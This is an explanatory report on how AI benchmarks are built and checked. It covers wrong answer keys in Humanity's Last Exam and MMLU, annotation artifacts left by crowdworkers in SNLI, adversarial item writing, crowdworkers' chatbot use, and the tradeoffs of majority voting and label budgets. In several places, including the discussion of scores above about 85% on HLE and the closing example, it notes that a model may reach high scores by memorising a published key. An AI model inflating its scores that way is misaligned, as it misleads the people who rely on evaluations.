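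The team's other two arguments are weaker. They say some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders may not find them in the literature. That may explain why a search failed to support an answer, but not why published research contradicted it. It also means nobody else can readily check the answer key. They also say some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while critics looked for an answer that was right on its own. This argument can't apply to exact-answer questions, which make up about three-quarters of HLE.

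For the benchmark as a whole, the team recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The team used the results to find and fix similar problems elsewhere, then repeated this with another 200 questions. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed. The team finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about five points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 10% and 20%.

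The HLE team say that this is in line with other well-known benchmarks. That comparison was reassuring when the best models scored 8%, because wrong keys could account for only a small part of their failures. It is less reassuring now that models score much higher. If all the disputed keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, so a large share of its remaining "errors" may be disputes over the key. A model that scored well above 85% would probably have learned some of the wrong answers from the published key.

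Models reached this range quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the first paper on the benchmark, said scores could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. No model had reached 10% at the time.

### Attempts to repair HLE

The organisers started correcting HLE soon after its release. Scale AI announced rewards for people who found major errors in the questions or answers, and the organisers checked each report, consulting the original author where necessary. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine. They removed the ones that were easy to look up, which made little difference to the scores.

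In February 2026, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a more thorough check of all 2,500 questions, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists first judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several leading models also attempted each question up to eight times, to reveal cases where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Internal experts then passed a question unchanged only if they found nothing wrong with either the question or the answer, and 668 questions met that standard.

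In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable. They could correct a question but not change what it was testing. Internal experts then chose among the proposals or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", either because experts couldn't agree or because settling the answer required knowledge or evidence the team didn't have.

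These numbers don't mean that 73% of HLE was wrong, because a revised question may have had any defect on the team's list, from a false answer to faulty notation or a badly written explanation. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions from fields where answers are harder to verify, or depend on convention, went into the uncertain group even if nobody had shown them to be wrong.

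The various checks used such different standards that their results are not really rival estimates of one error rate:

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts about 29% of answers |
| HLE team, one objection enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% disputed |
| HLE team, several reviewers and author's reply | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% disputed |
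| HLE team, second general audit | 200 from all subjects | 15.4% disputed |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% passed unchanged, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the original and corrected versions. Average scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. They also found that models' confidence in their answers was strongly associated with errors in the question or the answer key, which they see as a sign that the revisions worked.

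It probably is, since a model that had answered correctly would gain a point once somebody fixed the key. But the team used models to find suspicious questions and suggest some of the repairs. If experts favoured the models' answers in doubtful cases, scores would have risen even where the original key was correct. The experts had the final say, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A check by specialists who had not seen any model's answer would be more convincing.

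The makers of HLE have released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it without tools. This score isn't comparable with Fable's 74.2% on the original HLE, because the model, the questions and the access to tools all differ. It also isn't comparable with Artificial Analysis's earlier HLE results, which came from the 2,158 questions without images.

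Artificial Analysis also grade models that can't process images on all 1,000 questions, giving them only the text of the 272 that come with a picture. Unless such a model can guess some of those answers, its score can't go much above 73%. It may therefore score low because it can't see the pictures rather than because it lacks knowledge.

### Work tasks that have no single right answer

GPQA and HLE need questions with short, definite answers. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, instead uses tasks that specialists wrote, covering 44 occupations in nine major industries. A model receives instructions and often reference files, and has to produce one or more files, such as a document or a spreadsheet.

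A program can't grade such work by comparing it with an answer key, so OpenAI had experts grade it as well as write the items. Expert grading doesn't rely on a single key that could be wrong, and it can recognize that two quite different reports are both good. But it is slow, and the scores partly reflect the graders' preferences.

OpenAI has made 220 of the tasks public, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, with AI judges in place of the experts. In each comparison, one of three leading models ranks two pieces of work on the same task without knowing which models produced them. The firm then turns these rankings into Elo ratings, a system used in chess, in which a higher-rated model is expected to win more often.

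Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's autumn 2026 leaderboard with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the three means very little.

The ratings are also less connected to human work than the origin of the tasks might suggest. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tied the scale to human performance, but the current version ties it to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600. A rating of 1866 therefore shows that AI judges prefer one model's work to that of other models, but an accountant or a nurse might still find the work unacceptable. Replacing the human graders made the test much easier to run, but it removed the expert judgment that connected the test to professional standards.

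### The cost of hard questions

GDPval has 220 public tasks across 44 occupations, an average of five per occupation. That may be enough to compare models broadly, but not to show whether a model can do a particular job. The hard subset of CritPt has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Artificial Analysis runs every problem five times, which reduces random variation in a model's score on those problems but doesn't make them more representative of physics.

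Builders can't easily solve this by ordering more questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain why with a simple economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A question is most useful for comparing leading AI models when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do, because they all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As the models improve, builders need harder questions, which fewer people can write.

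Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing questions rises faster and faster, but this follows from their model's assumption that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last. They support the assumption with data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a labour platform, where work that depends on expert judgement pays more. The data are good evidence that expertise is expensive, but they don't establish how quickly the cost of a benchmark question grows.

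The same shortage affects checking. A builder who pays a specialist to write a question needs at least one other specialist to solve it without seeing the answer, and judging by HLE, one is often too few. Experts also wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, where working through a single solution can take a long time. If the budget is fixed, every extra check means fewer questions, so builders have to choose between a larger test with more doubtful answers and a smaller one with less precise scores.

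## What do crowdworkers add, and what patterns do they leave in the items?

Crowdwork costs far less than expert work. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of GPQA's 500 questions at more than $120,000, or about $240 each. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that an item in SNLI, a crowdsourced test of language understanding, cost about $0.50 to write and check. At that price, builders can collect hundreds of thousands of items. But crowdworkers usually earn a fixed sum per task, which encourages them to work fast, and people tend to reuse the same tricks when they write fast.

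Benchmark builders use crowds in three ways:

- **Writing items.** Freelancers did this for GSM8K. The builder gets new text and can specify what it should look like, for instance by asking for equal numbers of true and false statements.
- **Labelling existing material.** Workers might mark which of a set of online posts are offensive. This is quicker than writing, so several people can label the same item and the builder can compare their answers.
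- **Supplying real requests.** People who use a chatbot for their own purposes produce these without being asked. The requests cost the builder almost nothing and include things that nobody would think of putting in a test.

### How workers wrote SNLI

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The main hand-labelled tests of this skill had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. So Bowman, Angeli and colleagues collected 570,152 sentence pairs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). About 2,500 workers took part, each writing around 230 sentences on average.

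A worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Since workers wrote one caption of each kind, a model that guesses is right about a third of the time.

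Bowman and colleagues used captions because two sentences about one photo usually refer to the same things. Without a shared photo, this can be unclear. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they describe the same boat.

Four more workers labeled each of about 57,000 pairs, including the whole test set. Some workers were guessing at random, so Bowman and colleagues limited the job to about 30 they trusted. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of the pairs, and all five matched for 58%. This was a sensible way to check the labels, but it couldn't reveal whether thousands of workers were writing the same kinds of sentence.

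### Sentences that give away the answer

An easy way to contradict a caption about somebody doing something is to write that the person is asleep. In one of five randomly chosen pairs that Bowman and colleagues printed in their paper, a man inspects a uniform and the worker's false caption is "The man is sleeping". That item is fine on its own, but when many workers have the same idea, the word "sleeping" becomes a clue that the answer is "false", whatever the original caption was. Such a clue, left by the way people wrote or labelled the items, is called an annotation artifact.

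Two teams measured the problem in 2018 by training programs that saw only the worker's sentence and never the caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. Both also tested MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts. Without the caption there should be almost no way to tell which label is right, yet both programs did far better than chance:

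| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Worker's sentence only, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Worker's sentence only, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 55.5% |

The clues reflect how workers wrote the captions. They often wrote false captions as flat denials. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in false captions. Workers added details to captions that might be true, such as a reason or the word "tall", which made these captions longer. They left details out of true captions, so a dog became an "animal" and a guitar an "instrument". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions reinforced these habits, because the dog example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a reason ("to catch a stick").

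They then divided the test items into easy ones, which their program had got right without the caption, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap supports their conclusion that such models relied heavily on the clues. But 72.7% is still about twice the chance level, so the model must also have learned something about how the two sentences relate.

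Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If a builder removes every false caption that contains "no", the word remains only in true and possible captions and becomes a clue to those instead. Some clues are also part of the skill being tested, since a model should know that a dog is an animal.

Workers seem to leave more clues when they write sentences than when they only label them. Poliak and colleagues tried their program on ten datasets. On the two that workers had written, SNLI and MultiNLI, it beat always guessing the most common label by 20 to 35 percentage points. On five others, where people had only labelled pairs of sentences, it gained 5 to 7 points in two and nothing in the other three. Poliak and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from this, and the program also gained 21 points on a dataset that had been converted automatically from older data.

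Researchers haven't stopped using SNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested large language models on 10,000 of its pairs.

### Models that recognise the writer

Artifacts can also come from one person's habits. Builders often have a small group of reliable workers write most of the items. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models pick up the habits of such workers, using OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday-knowledge questions) and MultiNLI. One of the 84 OpenBookQA workers wrote 24% of the items the study examined from that dataset.

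Telling a model who had written each item raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gain was less than two points on CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, and on CommonsenseQA it could have been due to chance. A model could also often identify the writer from the text alone. It identified the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but did poorly on MultiNLI, which had 380 writers and no dominant group among them.

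The most important experiment tested models on writers whose work they hadn't seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random set of the same number of items. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. To check whether some writers had just set harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a writer's items into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, though the effect on MultiNLI was slight. The items in the first two benchmarks can't have been too hard for the model if a few examples of the writer's style helped that much.

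Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test items. This matters most when a model trains on a benchmark's own training set, as was usual in 2019.

### Better instructions and harder opponents

One remedy is to choose and instruct workers more carefully. According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), MultiNLI used an organised group of hired workers, who received extra examples and answers to common questions. It also used fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other texts instead of photo captions. The clues became weaker but didn't disappear, as the table above shows. Because the workers, guidance and texts all changed at once, we can't tell which change helped.

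Another remedy is to reward workers for items that a model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave Mechanical Turk workers a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a sentence that fitted the label but would fool a model. The model answered immediately. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other workers checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The writer earned a bonus if the label was confirmed. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new items and started again.

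One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the story, but the model labeled it as something that might or might not be true.

The checking was essential because, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a model also appears to fail when the answer key is wrong. The models disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the sentences, and the checkers confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those cases.

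This method removed the old clues but introduced new ones. A program that saw only the worker's sentence scored 29% to 33% on the new test sets after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, no better than guessing. After training on the new items as well, it scored 43% to 50%.

Kiela and colleagues turned the method into Dynabench, a public website where people try to fool current models at several language tasks. *Dynatask* (2022) made it easier for other researchers to set up their own tasks. The Dynabench team found that workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a line from a real product or service review than when they wrote one from scratch.

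When crowdworkers write items to fool a particular model, the items are especially hard for that model. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, workers wrote against a model called BERT, which scored 0% on that round's test set because the set contained only items it had failed. Another model, RoBERTa, scored 47.6% after the same training. In the second round, workers wrote against RoBERTa, which scored 19.3% while BERT scored 32.6%. On ordinary SNLI items, the two models were only 1.5 points apart. Ranking them by either round would mostly show which one the workers had been trying to fool.

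Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, add that items chosen because one model failed them at one moment may no longer represent the task. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest having crowdworkers try to fool several different models, and testing on ordinary items and items from earlier rounds too. They also say that the method is expensive. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00, twice as much as one in SNLI, and the price is likely to rise as models become harder to fool.

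### Workers who ask a chatbot

When Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, they could assume that people had written the sentences, but today a crowdworker can have a chatbot write them. The items then contain patterns typical of the chatbot's writing. If workers also use the chatbot to supply the answer key, the benchmark partly measures agreement with the chatbot.

The first estimates of how often crowdworkers use language models were high. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved a language model. But summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) used a similar task for that reason. It found that 53% of workers on Prolific, a platform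 aimed at researchers, copied and pasted text, compared with 89% in the Mechanical Turk study.

The gap between the two platforms was even wider in summer 2025. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on each platform. Based on signs such as pasted answers, they judged that under 10% of Prolific participants had used a language model, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used one.

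Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, have the best evidence so far on how often crowdworkers use ChatGPT for their work. They obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers used ChatGPT for 1% of these submissions, and the rate didn't rise over the three years. About 68% of the workers used it for at least one submission, but just 21 people accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

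The true rate could be higher than 1%, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the team didn't have. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than other workers to use it on a task. The figure covers only Prolific, not Mechanical Turk.

Even if 1% is right on average, a benchmark builder can't assume the rate will be that low for their own items, because writing hundreds of similar sentences is more like the tedious summarising task than a typical survey. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, so a single worker who relies heavily on a chatbot could compromise a large share of a benchmark.

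Benchmark builders may not notice when crowdworkers use AI, either. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen answers written by a language model, mostly judging by the writing style. On Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted work. They paid in all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a decision was on record. About half of the assisted work included multiple-choice answers, ratings or other short fixed responses, so labelling tasks can be affected even when they require no writing. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text.

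Some researchers now take precautions against workers using AI. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which workers labelled online posts about well-being, the team banned AI, blocked known browser agents (AI programs that operate a web page by themselves), flagged anyone who copied the text of a post, and hid three attention checks in each batch of 30 posts. Attention checks catch careless people, but chatbots pass them easily. Copying is a better sign of AI use, and Xu and Malkin found it fairly reliable. But when they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers went down.

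### Arena-Hard and requests from real users

A benchmark builder can avoid paid writers by collecting what people already ask chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send requests to AI models and vote for the better response. Li and colleagues used 200,000 of these requests to build Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 items.

Li and colleagues first removed duplicates, requests not in English and conversations with more than one turn, and had software sort the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then scored each request out of seven, giving one point for each quality it had, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or having a practical use. They dropped requests with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five. They then picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two requests from each. The scoring cost about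 $500, or $1 for each of the 500 items selected.

These requests have no answer key. A judge model compares each response with one from an older model, GPT-4-0314, and rates how much better or worse it is. It does this twice, swapping the order the second time, because a judge model can favour a response for its position. Testing one model costs about $20.

Li and colleagues applied the same selection method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared the selected requests with 250 drawn at random from the same collection. Model rankings based on the selected requests had a 91.5% correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena's voters, compared with 45.5% for the random requests. Many everyday requests are so easy or vague that they don't separate good models from bad ones.

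Judge models have their own biases. When Li and colleagues told one Llama model to give more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Correcting for length and formatting removed the advantage. When they applied this correction to both Arena-Hard and the human votes, the two rankings had a correlation of 98.6%. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. Adding a Google model as a second judge reduced these differences.

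The 98.6% shows that Arena-Hard reproduces the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors, but those visitors may not resemble other people who use AI. They chose to spend time on a site for comparing chatbots, so they are probably more interested in the technology than most. Nobody was paid to invent their requests, but the requests include only what visitors were willing to type into a public testing site, and few people would paste in a patient's notes or a confidential contract.

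The filter narrows this sample further. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored highly, while one named "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects, and that the benchmark leaves out other languages and longer conversations. Real users also want help with things like a difficult message to a friend, and Arena-Hard scores are weak evidence of how well a model would help them.

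### Breadth and disagreement

The best argument for crowdsourcing is that a few experts can't show how widely people differ in how they phrase things or in what they think is true. Some questions also have no experts. A linguist, for example, has no special authority on whether a joke is offensive. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) survey work by researchers who argue that labelling involves interpretation and that some items may have no single correct label.

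Even in SNLI, people disagree about some labels. One caption describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the worker's sentence says that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. Of the five people who labelled the pair, three said the sentence might be true, one said it was definitely true and one said it was definitely false. They may have disagreed about what can be inferred from a smile or a costume. If a single expert had labelled the pair, nobody would have known that the label was open to dispute.

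Crowdworkers are also good at finding models' weaknesses. The workers who wrote Adversarial NLI had no training in linguistics or AI, yet they regularly wrote items that some of the strongest language models of 2019 got wrong. They used wordplay, dates, idioms and facts about the world, a wider range than a small team would probably think of.

This argument only works if the crowd is broad, and Kiela and colleagues note that crowdworkers don't represent the general population and that a few of them may do most of the work. The workers also have to give their own opinions. In the study of ChatGPT histories, 55% of the AI-assisted submissions used the chatbot for something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a preference, which is what researchers go to a crowd for. Finally, the benchmark's builder has to keep everyone's answers, because a majority vote makes a three-to-two split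 look the same as unanimous agreement.

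## How is the correct answer decided, and how often is it wrong?

Benchmark builders settle the correct answer in four main ways. Each relies on an assumption, and each deals differently with questions on which informed people disagree:

| How the builder fixes the answer | What this assumes | What happens when informed people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits a published key | The original author was right and the copy is accurate | The author's choice stands, and nobody sees the dispute |
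| Asks experts to agree | The experts know the answer and judge independently | They argue it out or drop the question |
| Combines crowd labels | Most raters are right, and their mistakes differ | The larger group wins |
| Runs a program that checks the answer | The program checks exactly what the question asks | The program's author has already decided |

Answer keys taken from an existing source can contain copying errors as well as the original author's mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a review of MMLU, describes questions that refer to a missing earlier question and answer options that software garbled during extraction.

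Experts also miss errors in their own questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test written by specialists at several institutions, ran 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions and then reviewed 40 of them: 20 that every model had answered correctly and the 20 that the fewest had. Reviewers decided that 2 should be removed and 19 needed revision. This isn't an estimate of the test's overall error rate, because such extreme questions aren't typical of the other 340 and the reviewers belonged to the group that wrote the test.

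A program can sometimes check an answer without a stored key. For example, it can substitute a proposed solution into an equation and test whether the two sides are equal. GSM8K's grading program does a weaker check, comparing the response only with a stored number. Most tasks can't be checked as directly as an equation, and the software tests in SWE-bench both rejected correct fixes and accepted wrong ones.

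How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared an automated grader with two other AI models and with native speakers of eleven languages. Agreement with the grader was between 0.85 and 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.05 to 0.35 on whether a mistake was of a particular type, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can disagree just as much about quality. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks and found that, for every criterion, human raters fell short of high consensus on more than a third of the items.

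### Majority voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each rater picks the right one 80% of the time. If three raters answer independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Exactly two are right another 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. With five raters the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with eleven, 98.8%.

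Majority voting only works if raters make different mistakes. Many people believe that Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital of Australia, and asking more of them won't correct the error. Suppose all raters give the same wrong answer on 10 of every 100 items, and each is right eight times out of nine on the other 90. Each rater still scores 80% overall, but a majority of three is now right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise this above 90%.

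Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when raters share mistakes. If three raters made mistakes independently, they would all be wrong on fewer than 1 item in 100. With trap items, which lead raters to the same mistake, they are all wrong on about 10 in 100.

A simple majority vote also counts every rater equally, regardless of skill. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016), a mathematical study of how to combine labels, shows that majority voting is the best method only if all raters are equally accurate. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the builder would do better to use only the first rater's answers. But the builder has to know which raters are weaker, for instance by testing them on questions with known answers.

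### More items or more raters?

On a fixed budget, a builder who buys three labels per item can afford only a third as many items. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied whether it is better to label more items once or fewer items several times when ranking two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, such as toxic and harmless. They proved that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier, even though more of the labels are wrong. They suspect the same is true for small budgets, and a numerical search through nearly five billion combinations of settings supports this.

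The result is easier to believe with numbers. Take a budget of 3,000 labels, raters who are right 80% of the time, and two classifiers with true accuracies of 80% and 75%. If the classifiers and the raters all make their mistakes independently, the two designs compare as follows:

| | 3,000 items, one label each | 1,000 items, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80% | 89.6% |
| Expected score of the better classifier | 68.0% | 73.8% |
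| Expected score of the weaker classifier | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| Expected gap, in percentage points | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard error of the gap, in percentage points | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Chance that the better classifier fails to come first | about 0.3% | about 1.8% |

Wrong labels shrink the gap between the classifiers, because a classifier that answers a mislabeled item correctly loses the point. Using three raters per item instead of one makes the gap about a third larger. But it also leaves a third as many items, which increases chance variation by nearly three-quarters and more than cancels the benefit.

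The table also shows that a classifier that is right 80% of the time scores only 68% with single labels, so its score is a poor guide to its actual accuracy. Dorner and Hardt make an exception to single labelling for builders who need to know that accuracy, and another for items that are expensive to obtain. Social media posts cost almost nothing, so the builder may as well label more of them. But expert-written questions like GPQA's are expensive, and a second label on one is likely to be better value than another question.

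The proof also assumes that wrong labels don't favour the weaker classifier. If they do, collecting more single labels can make the wrong ranking more certain.

Some practical evidence supports the idea that model rankings hold up when labels are noisy. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a set of pictures that researchers gathered from the web using only their captions. Popular image-recognition models ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, a well-known set that people curated carefully.

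Google's advice, in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), is that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that builders often need more than ten. This advice comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which were based on real ratings of things like toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. Each simulation produced answers for a group of people and for two models. One model's answers followed the same pattern as the people's, while the other's included random noise. The team then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two models apart reliably, trying up to 500 raters per item.

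The best design depended on the scoring method. Accuracy measures only whether a model's most common answer matches the majority's, while total variation compares the full spread of answers. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so in 90% of its attempts. The model gets full marks for accuracy because "toxic" is the most common answer in both cases, but total variation penalizes the 30-point difference.

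With accuracy as the metric, the toxic comments needed 2,500 ratings at one level of noise, and a single rater per comment worked best. With total variation, 1,000 ratings were enough, but 120 raters per comment worked best. Google's accuracy results are mostly consistent with Dorner and Hardt's advice. The two teams give different advice because Dorner and Hardt want to know which classifier matches the majority more often, whereas Korn and Welty also want to know how well a model reflects the range of opinion, which a single rater per item can't reveal.

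One exception to the pattern is a set of tweets about jobs with twelve possible labels, for which accuracy did best with 100 raters per tweet in the main statistical test. Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only two labels, and they had suggested that using several raters might be worthwhile when there are more than two labels.

At 120 ratings per comment, a thousand ratings cover only eight comments, which can't represent everything people find offensive online. Pandita and colleagues also haven't tested their designs by collecting new ratings, which they say was beyond their budget. A builder who wants to measure opinion probably needs more than five raters per item, but also far more than eight items.

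### Two checks of MMLU's answer key

Errors can survive for years in a popular benchmark. MMLU came out in 2020, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* reviewed it four years later. Reviewers rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, first for clear wording and then for a correct answer key. The rechecked set is called MMLU-Redux. Counting both unclear questions and wrong keys as errors, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained an error. Among the virology questions they checked, 57% did.

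On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that used AI models to look for more errors. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the answer key.

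One of these questions is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when an American imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key lists "both fall" as correct. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts what a country produces. The purchase adds the same amount to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

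Yue and Vance settled 63 of the 69 disputes, and the answer key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the second, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new.

These results are good evidence that when a dozen leading models all reject a question's key, the most likely explanation is that the key is wrong. They don't show how many keys are wrong in total, because the search covered only questions on which the models were unanimous.

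### What a search by model agreement can miss

The same 5,406 questions included 85 whose answer keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with the old key on only 34 of them (40%), so a search that relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51.

If the search caught the same 40% of all the wrong keys, the 63 it found would put the total at about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number could well be higher. Human reviewers probably spotted the more obvious errors, which models are also more likely to catch, so the search may have found less than 40% of the rest.

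Because the search requires all the models to agree, a single dissenting model is enough to hide an error. Even if each of 12 models were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would all be right on only 54% of questions. A model that has memorised the benchmark may also repeat the wrong key and break the unanimity. The search also misses questions where the models make the same mistake as the answer key, and questions with two defensible answers where some models choose the one in the key.

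Agreement can produce false alarms too, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the auditors shuffled the answers between questions. Some of that overlap must come from wrong keys, since two models that both answer correctly will agree and both be marked wrong. But the overlap is still a good reason not to treat agreement among 12 models as 12 independent checks, particularly when several come from the same company.

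*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found less clear-cut results than Yue and Vance did. On 107 questions, none of its 12 models matched the answer key, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the keys without seeing the other models' answers. After a second check, 59 of the 94 questions still looked faulty. The results may differ from Yue and Vance's partly because the study used a looser standard of eight models out of 12, and partly because the auditor could make the same mistakes as the other models or miss a faulty question. The researchers have released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

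Using models' agreement to choose which questions to review can miss a wrong answer key that every model matches. The only way to find such an error is to recheck questions that all the models got "right". The medical audit did this with 60 of its 612 questions, drawn at random from those that all 12 models had answered "correctly". The 612 also included 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. BioEVAL's reviewers also rechecked questions that every model got right.

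### Wrong keys and the highest honest score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and its answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A model that answers every item correctly is marked wrong on those 60 and scores 94%. A model that has memorised the key scores 100%, six points higher, even if it knows less about the subject.

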